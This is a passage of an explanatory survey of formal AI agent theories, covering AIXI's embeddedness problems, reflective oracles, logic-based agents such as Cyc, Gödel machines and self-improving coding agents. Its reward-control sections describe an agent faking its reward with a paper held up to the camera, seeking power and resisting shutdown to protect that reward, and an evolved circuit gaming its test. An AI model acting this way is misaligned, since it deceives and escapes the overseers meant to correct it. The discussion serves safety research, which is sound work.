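Another problem arises when the environment has access to the agent's program. In the 2014 post *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute placed AIXItl in Botworld, a simulated world where robots can inspect and rewrite one another.

Suppose another robot will trade only if it can see from the agent's code that the agent will pay later. An agent that could rewrite itself might add a binding promise to its program. AIXItl can't do this if its output controls only the movements of its own robot body. If the designer also connects the output to AIXItl's own code, AIXItl can change that code, but it could easily disable itself, and after the first change the body may no longer be running AIXItl.

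A commenter on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine. Each action would be a complete new program for the robot, written in a language in which every program eventually finishes. The machine would run this program and then reload AIXItl from a backup that the program couldn't reach. The agent could then change its visible code without destroying AIXItl, but only because someone had built the virtual machine and protected the backup.

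Wyeth replies that such situations almost never occur, and that people would handle them badly too. If a doctor agreed to treat a patient only when a brain scan showed a particular pattern, most patients could do little more than try to think the right sort of thought. He suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a mental workspace, where some of its actions start computations and some of its percepts are the results. This would let it direct its thinking roughly as a person does.

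Soares's broader complaint is that AIXI can't be used to study agents that acquire more computing resources or redesign themselves. Wyeth agrees that this is true of the original model. But he doubts that a system needs to modify itself to reach human level, so the omission would matter more for what comes after the first general AI.

His general reply to these objections is that people survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from the physical world. Evolution protected them with pain and other crude mechanisms, and they eventually discovered neuroscience anyway. He adds that the usual training of large language models doesn't deal with embeddedness either, yet many people expect those models to lead to general AI.

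The comparison with people is persuasive evidence that general intelligence doesn't require a correct theory of the self. It is weaker evidence that an AIXI-like agent wouldn't harm itself. A medieval dualist knew that a blow to the head could be fatal and had inherited a strong fear of falling rocks. An agent without that knowledge and fear might need careful supervision for a long time.

Wyeth has since softened his position and now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but too informal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) therefore treat the commonly claimed failures rigorously in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Other researchers have tried starting over with an agent that is part of the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), for example, define a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes and can modify in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*.

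### Reflective oracles and agents that predict themselves

AIXI can't represent itself in its own hypotheses, and this causes the most trouble when it meets other agents like itself. Two AIXI agents playing a game can't represent each other either, because each is more complex than any hypothesis the other can consider. Letting both consider more complex hypotheses doesn't help if the agents then become more complex than those hypotheses too.

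Reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices mentioned in connection with Self-AIXI, break this cycle. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015. The oracle receives a program, which may itself consult the oracle, and a probability $p$. It answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If the true probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

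This last rule avoids the contradiction behind the halting problem. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule allows a random answer in that case.

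An AIXI-like agent with a reflective oracle can consider all programs that use the oracle. The agent needs only the oracle to choose its actions, so it can model itself and other agents of the same kind. It therefore gives some initial weight to the truth, which researchers call the grain-of-truth property. A reflective oracle is not a practical device, but in 2016 Leike and two colleagues showed that one version is limit-computable.

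Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use this construction for agents that, like Self-AIXI, predict their own actions as well as their percepts. The team is mostly from Google and includes Hutter. AIXI's hypotheses describe an environment that takes its actions as input, while these agents' hypotheses describe a "universe" that includes the agent and its environment. An agent's own behaviour can therefore give it evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents.

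The difference shows up in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's always expects to earn more by defecting. For instance, if it thinks the other player has a 50% chance of cooperating, it expects to earn 3 by defecting and only 1.5 by cooperating.

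Now suppose the agent assigns probability $q$ to the other player making the same choice as it does. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $3q$, and defecting has an expected payoff of $q + 5(1-q)$. Cooperating is better when $q$ is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. For two identical copies, $q$ is 1, so they cooperate and get 3 each instead of the 1 each they would get if both defected.

This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting even against a copy of oneself. Meulemans and colleagues' result therefore depends partly on the choice of decision theory, and philosophers still disagree about which is right.

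In their universal version, the belief in similarity follows from the preference for short programs. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits. If the second agent is a copy of the first, the description takes little more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes with similar agents.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given the grain-of-truth property, their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs. This equilibrium needn't be good for anyone, because an agent's beliefs about choices it never makes may remain wrong, as with the dogmatic prior.

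The work removes the strict barrier between AIXI and its hypotheses, at least for an ideal agent with an oracle. Embeddedness therefore looks more like a gap that researchers can close than a basic contradiction in the theory. But the work gives engineers no method for protecting a robot's computer from physical damage, such as a dropped anvil, and a first general AI would probably need that method before it needed the theorem.

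### Control of the reward

AIXI maximises the reward signal it receives, whatever its designers meant the signal to represent. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne illustrated the danger with a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from ordinary experience whether the reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera.

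An agent with a long horizon risks little by testing the trick. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per turn, the trick earns 1 per turn if it works, and 1,000 turns are left. If the trick fails, the agent loses one turn's reward and goes back to work. Trying it therefore raises the agent's expected total reward whenever the chance of success is more than about 0.4%. The threat of punishment could change this calculation, but only while the agent expected people to be able to punish it.

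An agent that controlled its own reward would still have a reason to guard against people who might switch it off or take that control away. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever kind of reward they chose. This is an objection to building AIXI, but hardly evidence that it wouldn't be intelligent, since an agent would need considerable ability to outwit the people who control its reward. A less capable agent might find an easy way to tamper with the signal and stop doing anything useful, without endangering its designers.

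One response is to limit what the agent can gain by seeking power. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, describes BoMAI, a variant of AIXI that works in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it eventually has no incentive to seek power outside the room. This protection depends on the room being secure, and BoMAI is as impractical to run as AIXI. Its designers hope that more practical systems can later use its safety features.

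### Replacing the reward with another goal

Wyeth and Hutter instead generalise AIXI so that it can pursue other goals. Their agent assigns a utility, or degree of desirability, to each possible history of actions and percepts, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The percepts don't need to include a reward. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which aim to learn as much as possible about their environment, are an earlier example.

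Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent earns $1 - 1/t$ for pressing a button for the first time on step $t$. Waiting one more step always earns slightly more, but never pressing the button earns nothing, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring that events make less and less difference to the utility the further in the future they are. They prove that an optimal policy always exists under this condition.

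Defining AIXI also requires deciding what it means when a program in the mixture stops producing percepts. One interpretation is that the agent has died. In one example, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is then worth 1, while always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

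Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the silence as ignorance about what comes next, and assume the worst continuation. But the lowest possible reward in this example is 1, so the worst continuation is no worse than playing safe. Always taking the risk is now worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. The same beliefs and rewards lead to opposite choices, depending on how the designer interprets a program that has stopped. The first interpretation also causes trouble when every possible reward is negative, because an agent that counts death as zero will then try to die, as Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016.

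Choosing the utility function remains the hardest part. The function depends only on the history of actions and percepts, so an agent that values seeing happy people could satisfy itself with a photograph of them in front of its camera. Wyeth acknowledges that specifying a goal that matches human values is roughly equivalent to the whole problem of aligning AI. The generalised theory separates this problem from that of making the agent intelligent, so somebody could build an intelligent agent without knowing how to specify such a goal.

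## What happened to agents that reason by logical proof?

Designers specify both AIXI and logic-based agents completely in advance, which Hutter considers a strength because it leaves no gaps for later researchers to fill. But AIXI learns by probability, while a logic-based agent deduces what follows from sentences that people have written. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the human mind can't be a computer. Hutter thinks that giving deduction no basic role answers their argument, because they wrongly assume that a mind, human or artificial, is an infallible deductive machine.

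Researchers who did build on deduction started four decades before AIXI, and for much of that time theirs was the leading approach to AI.

### McCarthy's advice taker

The American computer scientist John McCarthy presented an early design at a conference in December 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed the "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it facts in a formal language. McCarthy also considered letting a machine try arbitrary programs, much as AIXItl would later do. He rejected the idea because interesting behaviour is extremely rare among arbitrary programs and a small improvement in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the program. He thought a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

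His example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program has these premises, which McCarthy wrote as logical formulas:

- The man is at the desk, and the desk and the car are at home.
- The home and the airport are in the county.
- If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
- The home is walkable, so the man can walk between any two points in it.
- The county is drivable, so he can drive between any two points in it if he is at the car.
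- He wants to be at the airport.

The program deduces that he can walk from the desk to the car, because both are at home. He can then drive to the airport, where he wants to be, because home and the airport are both in the county. A final rule turns the first step of any plan that leads to something he wants into a command, here *do(go(desk, car, walking))*, and the program carries it out.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, told McCarthy that the talk belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that a taxi to the airport might be cheaper and that the premises left out when the flight leaves. His main objection was that a machine storing millions of facts would have to find the few that matter for this trip. McCarthy had suggested filing facts by subject, so that the goal of getting somewhere would lead the program to the rules about travel.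 McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he expected the conceptual difficulties to show up in small examples, and thought that adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved them there.

### The frame problem

One difficulty did show up in small examples. McCarthy's premises ignore time, so after the man has walked to the car, the program still has the premise that he is at his desk. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes attached each fact to a situation, such as "before the walk" or "after the walk". The program then had to prove which facts from before the walk were still true after it. It had no premise that walking to a car leaves the car where it is, so it couldn't prove that the man could drive away.

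Agents that reason by logical proof face the frame problem, which is that they need rules to prove what an action leaves unchanged. The designer can add a rule that walking doesn't move cars, another that walking doesn't move airports, and so on. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts that could change, the designer may need almost 100,000 such rules.

A single rule, that everything stays the same unless something changes it, would be much shorter. But in ordinary logic, a new premise can never cancel an earlier conclusion, so the rule can't include that kind of "unless". Around 1980 several researchers developed logics that allow such exceptions. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that these logics could fail on a very simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The obvious conclusion is that the gun stays loaded and the man dies. The logics also allowed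 the gun to become unloaded during the wait, in which case the man survives. Each version has one exception to the rule, so the rule gave no grounds for choosing the first.

In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to fix this problem by writing one rule for each changeable fact, listing everything that could change it. The example then needs 1,000 rules instead of 100,000. This works well in a factory or a puzzle, where the designer knows all the causes. But a car left at home could be stolen, towed, swept away by a flood or borrowed by the owner's son, and a designer can't list every possibility.

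### McDermott's change of mind

In 1978, Hayes called for an all-out effort to write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic. McDermott had worked on similar projects for years, but in *A critique of pure reason* (1987) he argued that they had made little progress because most reasoning isn't deduction. For example, a doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles is picking the best explanation rather than deducing the diagnosis, since other illnesses cause rashes too.

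Doyle largely agreed with him in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987). McCarthy did not abandon logic, but he wrote in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that Hayes was on the wrong track. He admitted, though, that it wasn't obvious how to set up a general logical framework for everyday physics.

A supporter of logic could reply that the doctor's reasoning becomes deductive once the premises include probabilities. If measles accounts for 30% of such rashes, a program can calculate the chance that this patient has it. But someone has to get the 30% from data, a step that AIXI's theory covers and logic leaves out.

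### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, another American computer scientist, thought that programs lacked common sense mainly because nobody had given them enough knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, which became by far the largest attempt to supply that knowledge by hand. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the team took ordinary sentences and looked for what a writer expects every reader to know. For example, if a sentence says that someone led a horse into a barn while "its head" was wet, readers know that the head is the horse's. The team therefore recorded that horses have heads and barns don't, then generalized from horses to all animals. They added that an animal normally has one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it.

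Cyc could combine such rules into arguments. For example, it could conclude that a woman who sees her daughter take her first step is probably smiling. The argument uses the rules that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy and smile when someone they love achieves something.

The rules took about 2,000 person-years to write. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu gives a total of 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million, which works out to about $7 per rule and 60 rules per person per working day.

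Cyc also had to find the right rules quickly. Its language could express thoughts such as "she hopes he believes that the train is late", but searching for proofs in such an expressive language is extremely slow. So the team wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One handles locations within locations, so Cyc can look up at once that Austin is in the Milky Way. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on their answers.

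Cyc's developers kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat reports in a footnote that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. This is strong evidence against general proof as the basis of an intelligent agent, and it comes from the person with most reason to defend it. Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine would find the relevant facts. Cyc's developers had people work this out in advance for one kind of problem after another.

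Long arguments were also less reliable than they looked, because nearly all of Cyc's rules have exceptions. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 100 are right only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors. Cyc searched for arguments for and against a conclusion to reduce this risk, and it could show people every step to check.

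Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc spotted a possible case of insider trading from an organisational chart. Two people had sat next to each other years before, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. Liu nevertheless concludes that Cyc failed and showed no evidence of general intelligence. Cycorp, the company behind it, was so secretive that outsiders had little to examine.

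Marcus is more sympathetic in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, and argues that somebody still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense. He and Lenat proposed combining Cyc with large language models so that each could check the other. But language models learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it as rules. Even if they use that knowledge less reliably than Lenat wanted, they have removed the main reason for writing 30 million rules by hand.

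### The Gödel machine

McCarthy had also wanted a machine that could improve the mechanism by which it improves. Cyc never came close, but in 2003 Schmidhuber, who had also proposed the speed prior, described a program that would do this by proof. His Gödel machine works as follows:

1. The designer writes axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its goal, the cost of each computation and whatever is known about the environment. The axioms also describe the machine's own program in full.
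2. The machine divides its time between its ordinary work and a systematic search for proofs.
3. The search looks for a proof that switching to some particular new program now would achieve more of the goal, on average, than continuing with the present one.
4. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the search for proofs.

While the machine keeps its present program, it also keeps searching for a better one. If a small improvement would prevent a much larger one that the search was about to find, waiting is worth more, so the machine can't prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber therefore calls each switch globally optimal, given the axioms. He also notes that AIXItl could do the ordinary work at first, until the machine proved something else was better.

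Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the third step is the main reason. Suppose a rewrite saves one second per task but takes an hour to install. It is worth making only if the machine has more than 3,600 tasks ahead of it. The machine therefore has to prove both that the new code is faster and that it will have enough tasks to make up for the hour. Proving the second would require axioms that describe the environment in detail, but a general AI has to cope with environments that nobody has described.

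Facts about programs are hard to prove even when there is no environment to consider. No method can determine what every program will do, and some real improvements can't be proved from the machine's axioms. The time needed for a systematic search also grows exponentially with the length of the proof, a problem AIXItl shares. Simple changes, such as removing a redundant calculation, may have short proofs, but it is much harder to imagine a proof that a new way of learning languages is better.

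Rewriting itself also wouldn't let a Gödel machine solve problems that no fixed program can solve. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if the machine's outside resources stay the same, one unchanging program can simulate the entire process, including the rewrites. The machine could still become much faster, which might be enough for practical purposes.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

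A different obstacle appears when the new program will make its decisions by proof. The old program can't check every future decision in advance, especially if the new one is faster or smarter. It would have to approve the new program on general grounds, by reasoning that the new program acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and that whatever it proves is true.

If both programs use the same proof system, the last part of this reasoning is unavailable. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P itself. A consistent system can therefore prove such an if-then claim only for statements it can prove anyway. If it could prove the claim for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

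The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose system T proves that if T proves P, then P is true. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because adding "P is false" leads to a contradiction only if T proves P. The enlarged system has proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

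Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that a self-improving agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor must then choose a still weaker system for its own successor. If the first agent starts at level 100 and each successor drops one level, the process stops after 100 rewrites.

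Löb's theorem is a problem only for agents that insist on proof, such as the Gödel machine and its relatives, and not for self-improvement in general. An agent that accepts strong evidence can approve a successor that reasons as it does, just as an engineer replaces one calculator with another without first proving that arithmetic is consistent.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give up proof altogether. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, an extra tool might make a programming agent better or worse, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system instead makes the change and tests the result.

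The system starts with one programming agent, which consists of an existing language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. It favors agents with high scores and agents with few descendants, but any agent can be picked. The chosen agent looks through its own test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code. It keeps even versions that score worse than their parents, because they may contain ideas that become useful several generations later.

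After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real repair jobs in Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a step in which a model reviews the proposed solution. Zhang and colleagues found that the system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, and also when it kept no archive and always built on the latest agent.

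The results show that a program can usefully rewrite its own code without proving anything. But the system improved only the code around its language model, which stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues leave training a better model to future work because of the cost. They also assume that an agent that is better at programming tasks is better at improving itself. This is reasonable for an agent whose improvements are programming tasks, but less so for a system meant to become good at medicine or law.

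A test is also weaker evidence than a proof. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will solve at least seven in a random sample of ten about one time in six, so a good score on a small sample may be luck. Zhang and colleagues start with ten tasks, then test the more promising agents on additional ones. Larger samples reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the tasks are a poor guide to the work people want done.

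Several successors have tried to remove these limits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because the agent that performs best doesn't always produce the best descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem by the machine's designers that, under certain assumptions, a program with perfect knowledge of this measure could simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice the program has to estimate the measure from tests, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the method as an approximation to the ideal. The same survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

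In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents couldn't change the human-written rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. They also had no separate improvement procedure to work on when the task wasn't programming. *Hyperagents* (2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that writes new versions into one program, which can edit both. This comes close to McCarthy's requirement that the improving mechanism should be improvable, and it extends the approach beyond programming. These systems take their name and the idea of self-modification from the Gödel machine, but their abilities come from neural networks trained on large amounts of data.

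### Beliefs about what nobody has proved

A real agent may have to bet on a mathematical statement long before it could prove it. Testing doesn't help much if the statement is too general to check case by case. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help either, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. This suits AIXI, which has unlimited time to calculate, but not a real agent.

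In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a method called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 0.7 represents a belief of 70%. The method updates its prices every day while a separate program slowly proves more theorems. It sets prices so that no trader whose strategy a reasonably fast program can carry out can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

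Suppose the market trades statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", for digits too far out for any trader to calculate in time. If the price stayed at 0.3, a trader could keep selling shares, waiting for earlier bets to settle before making too many new ones. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader would gain 0.2 per share on average, without limit. To prevent this, the price has to approach 0.1.

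Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other guarantees from the same requirement:

- The price of each statement settles down in the long run, and the final prices are consistent with one another and with logic.
- If a fast program can list an endless series of provable statements, their prices approach 1 as the list goes on, even if each proof takes far too long to find in time.
- A statement that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove ends up with a price strictly between 0 and 1.
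- The method becomes confident that its own axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to a given length, and the length can grow very quickly.

The last guarantee eases the problem with Löb's theorem. Gödel's result prevents a system from proving its own consistency, but the system can still give a high probability to each limited version of that claim. An agent might accept a successor on the basis of those probabilities. However, logical induction only assigns probabilities, so somebody would still have to build an agent that uses them to choose actions.

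The published algorithm for logical induction requires an enormous amount of computation. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders and searches by brute force for prices that none of them can exploit. Its guarantees concern the long run, and no program can calculate in general how long that is. Such a program could tell provable statements from disprovable ones by waiting long enough and looking at the prices, which logicians have shown no program can do in every case. Logical induction is therefore like Solomonoff's predictor in that it describes good reasoning precisely but nobody can use it directly.

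### Neural networks that write proofs

Formal logic has been much more successful as a way of checking work. Davis (2017), in *Proof Verification Technology and Physics*, explains that a formal proof changes symbols step by step according to fixed rules, so a program can check it without understanding or intuition. By then mathematicians had used such software to verify the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and most of the theorems in an undergraduate course. But people had to supply the proofs in painstaking detail.

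Neural networks can now do much of that work. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own checker. A network generates possible next steps from what remains to be proved. Lean rejects the invalid ones and shows what each valid step leaves to prove, while a tree search selects which to pursue. Proofs that Lean accepts become training data that improves the network. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although people had to translate the problems into Lean and some took it up to three days.

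Progress since then has been rapid. Genewein and colleagues list a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, among the AI results of 2026. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's software produced in a single batch, many with Lean proofs. A reader who trusts Lean does not have to trust the model that wrote a proof, but still has to check that the formal statement means what the author claims.

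A network paired with Lean is not a logic-based agent. Its knowledge is stored in numbers adjusted during training, not in a list of sentences, and it chooses each step because similar steps have tended to work. Logic is used only to check the result. In AlphaProof, the network picks out the few useful facts from a vast number of true ones, which Bar-Hillel thought no program could do. Cyc's programmers did this by hand for 1,100 kinds of problem.

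The combination also depends on having a precise statement to prove. Mathematics and some kinds of software provide one, but most of the work a general AI would have to do does not. For example, a checker can confirm that the trip to the airport follows from McCarthy's premises, but it can't confirm that the car will start.

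## Why might a formal design still be worth pursuing?

Despite the problems with AIXI and with agents that reason by proof, some researchers want to specify an agent mathematically before anyone builds it. They hope this will show engineers what they are missing, make the agent safer, or at least guide people who build something else.

### Solving the unlimited problem first

Nate Soares argued in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that programmers who couldn't solve a problem with a computer the size of Jupiter probably aren't ready to solve it with an ordinary one. Hutter likewise starts by assuming unlimited computing resources.

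Soares's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that seemed to play the game. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess move does not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how a computer could play perfectly. It would follow every possible game to its end, then work backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move.

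Shannon knew that nobody could run this program. He estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ possible games, so a computer that examined a million per second would need more than $10^{106}$ years. IBM's Deep Blue first won a game against the world champion 46 years after Shannon's paper. Like Shannon's program, it searched a tree of moves, but it stopped long before the end of most games and estimated how good the positions it had reached were. Soares argues that without the idea of searching such a tree, nobody would have been ready to write a practical chess program.

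The chess example is less favourable to AIXI than it looks. Shannon's paper also described a practical program that would look a few moves ahead and score the resulting position, partly by counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. A perfect player doesn't need these scores, because it can calculate how every game ends. Practical chess therefore needed an idea that the unlimited solution didn't contain. Programmers could also make chess programs stronger by having them search deeper, whereas the best evidence of such steady improvement in an approximation of AIXI comes from a single game, Pac-Man.

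By contrast, one critic argued in an online discussion with MIRI's researchers that because the theory of AIXI became very simple once Hutter ignored computing time, all the difficulty of general AI must lie in the practicalities. The critic expected the first general AI to combine many specialised techniques, as the human brain seems to, and thought that work on unlimited agents was probably a complete waste of time.

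A MIRI researcher replied that engineers often decide what a component must do before they decide how. Someone could design a safe agent around Solomonoff's predictor, then ask whether a neural network predicts well enough to replace it. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the agent's guarantees would still hold after the replacement only if they didn't require a better predictor than the network.

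Historical examples don't settle the disagreement. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built one. But Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose machine a century earlier, and Konrad Zuse built one in 1941, possibly without knowing of Turing's work. Soares also points to probabilistic graphical models, which Judea Pearl and others developed in the 1980s. These are diagrams of which facts influence which others, with rules for updating their probabilities. They replaced some of the improvised rules in earlier AI programs. Another critic answered that they had become dominant in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were replacing hand-written rules almost everywhere else.

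Soares has a better argument, based on a problem that AIXI doesn't solve even with unlimited computing power. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI could learn to answer well by brute force. (If the box could be broken, AIXI might tamper with the score.) Now suppose the goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. To pursue it, the agent must look inside its model of the world and find carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and it sees only their output, so it can't count the atoms in them. A better agent would also have to keep recognising diamond after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares writes that nobody knows how to program such an agent, even by brute force.

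One reader of his essay suspected that the puzzle comes from imagining unlimited computing power. On this view, a real agent would keep its model of atoms alongside a model of particles, rather than replace one with the other, and use whichever suited the task. The designer would then have to keep the two consistent, and experiments with learning systems might be the best way to work out how. In reply to a similar objection, Soares said that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because nobody has to use it. That is true, but a researcher who assumes unlimited computing power may still spend years on a question that matters only to an agent that has it. A first general AI would also need to recognise diamonds only about as reliably as people do, and people manage this without a theory of how their concepts carry over to a new theory of physics.

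### Wang's objection

The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), objects to starting with a theory of agents that have no resource limits. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, such a theory does not describe intelligence.

"Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A pocket calculator has limited memory, but enough for every sum it accepts, and it rejects the others. An intelligent system, as Wang defines it, has fixed processing power, can receive a new task at any moment, must answer while the answer is still useful, and can't refuse a task because of its subject. So it will often have neither a reliable method nor the time to consider every possibility. Wang adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to examine every possibility and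 pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", in a passage that Wang quotes in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. They argue that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Wang answers that systems with and without resource limits have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily approach an unlimited one as it gets more resources.

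Chess partly supports Wang, since a player with limited time needs a way to judge unfinished games and a perfect player doesn't. Similarly, a real agent has to decide what to forget, which problem to work on first and when to stop thinking. AIXI never faces these decisions, and its formula doesn't help a real agent's designer with them. Wang's other complaint, that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment, is less convincing, because an environment program can respond to an action in any computable way, including by changing permanently.

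*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks Wang's definition among those closest to a consensus. However, Wang counts the attempt to adapt, not the result, so a system could be intelligent in his sense and still fail at most of its tasks. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept that coping with insufficient knowledge and resources is a key part of intelligence, but want the definition to also refer to what the system can do. The definition of general AI given earlier depends entirely on what a system can do, so a machine that matched the median human on most tasks would qualify even if it used brute force.

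Wang has nothing against formal designs as such. His own, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), stores its knowledge as logical sentences but doesn't treat any of them as certain. Each has two numbers, which depend on the evidence so far. If $w$ pieces of evidence bear on a sentence and $w^+$ of them support it, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

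in the usual setting. After four black ravens, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. After 99 black ravens and a white one, the frequency is 0.99 and the confidence is also about 0.99. NARS divides its time among many tasks according to their priority and seldom finishes any of them completely, so it may give a different answer when someone repeats a question.

Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" is another way to put the limits into the theory. Under this definition, the optimal program is the one that would perform best on a particular machine, counting the time it spends thinking. This avoids Wang's complaint about unlimited resources, although he objects that his own system has to assemble new procedures instead of selecting one from a given set. The definition also doesn't provide a way to find the best program, which was the difficulty with AIXItl.

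### Understanding an agent before it runs

The safety argument for a formal design doesn't depend on it being the quickest route to general AI. In an essay for MIRI, Soares illustrates the argument with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit didn't use the capacitors that human designers consider essential. Instead, it used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

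The circuit passed its test but would have failed in a room without that computer. If a simulation of the circuit board left out radio waves, tests on it wouldn't have revealed the danger. Soares concludes that testing an AI smarter than people is essential but not sufficient. Its designers also need to understand how it searches for solutions and why it will find only acceptable ones.

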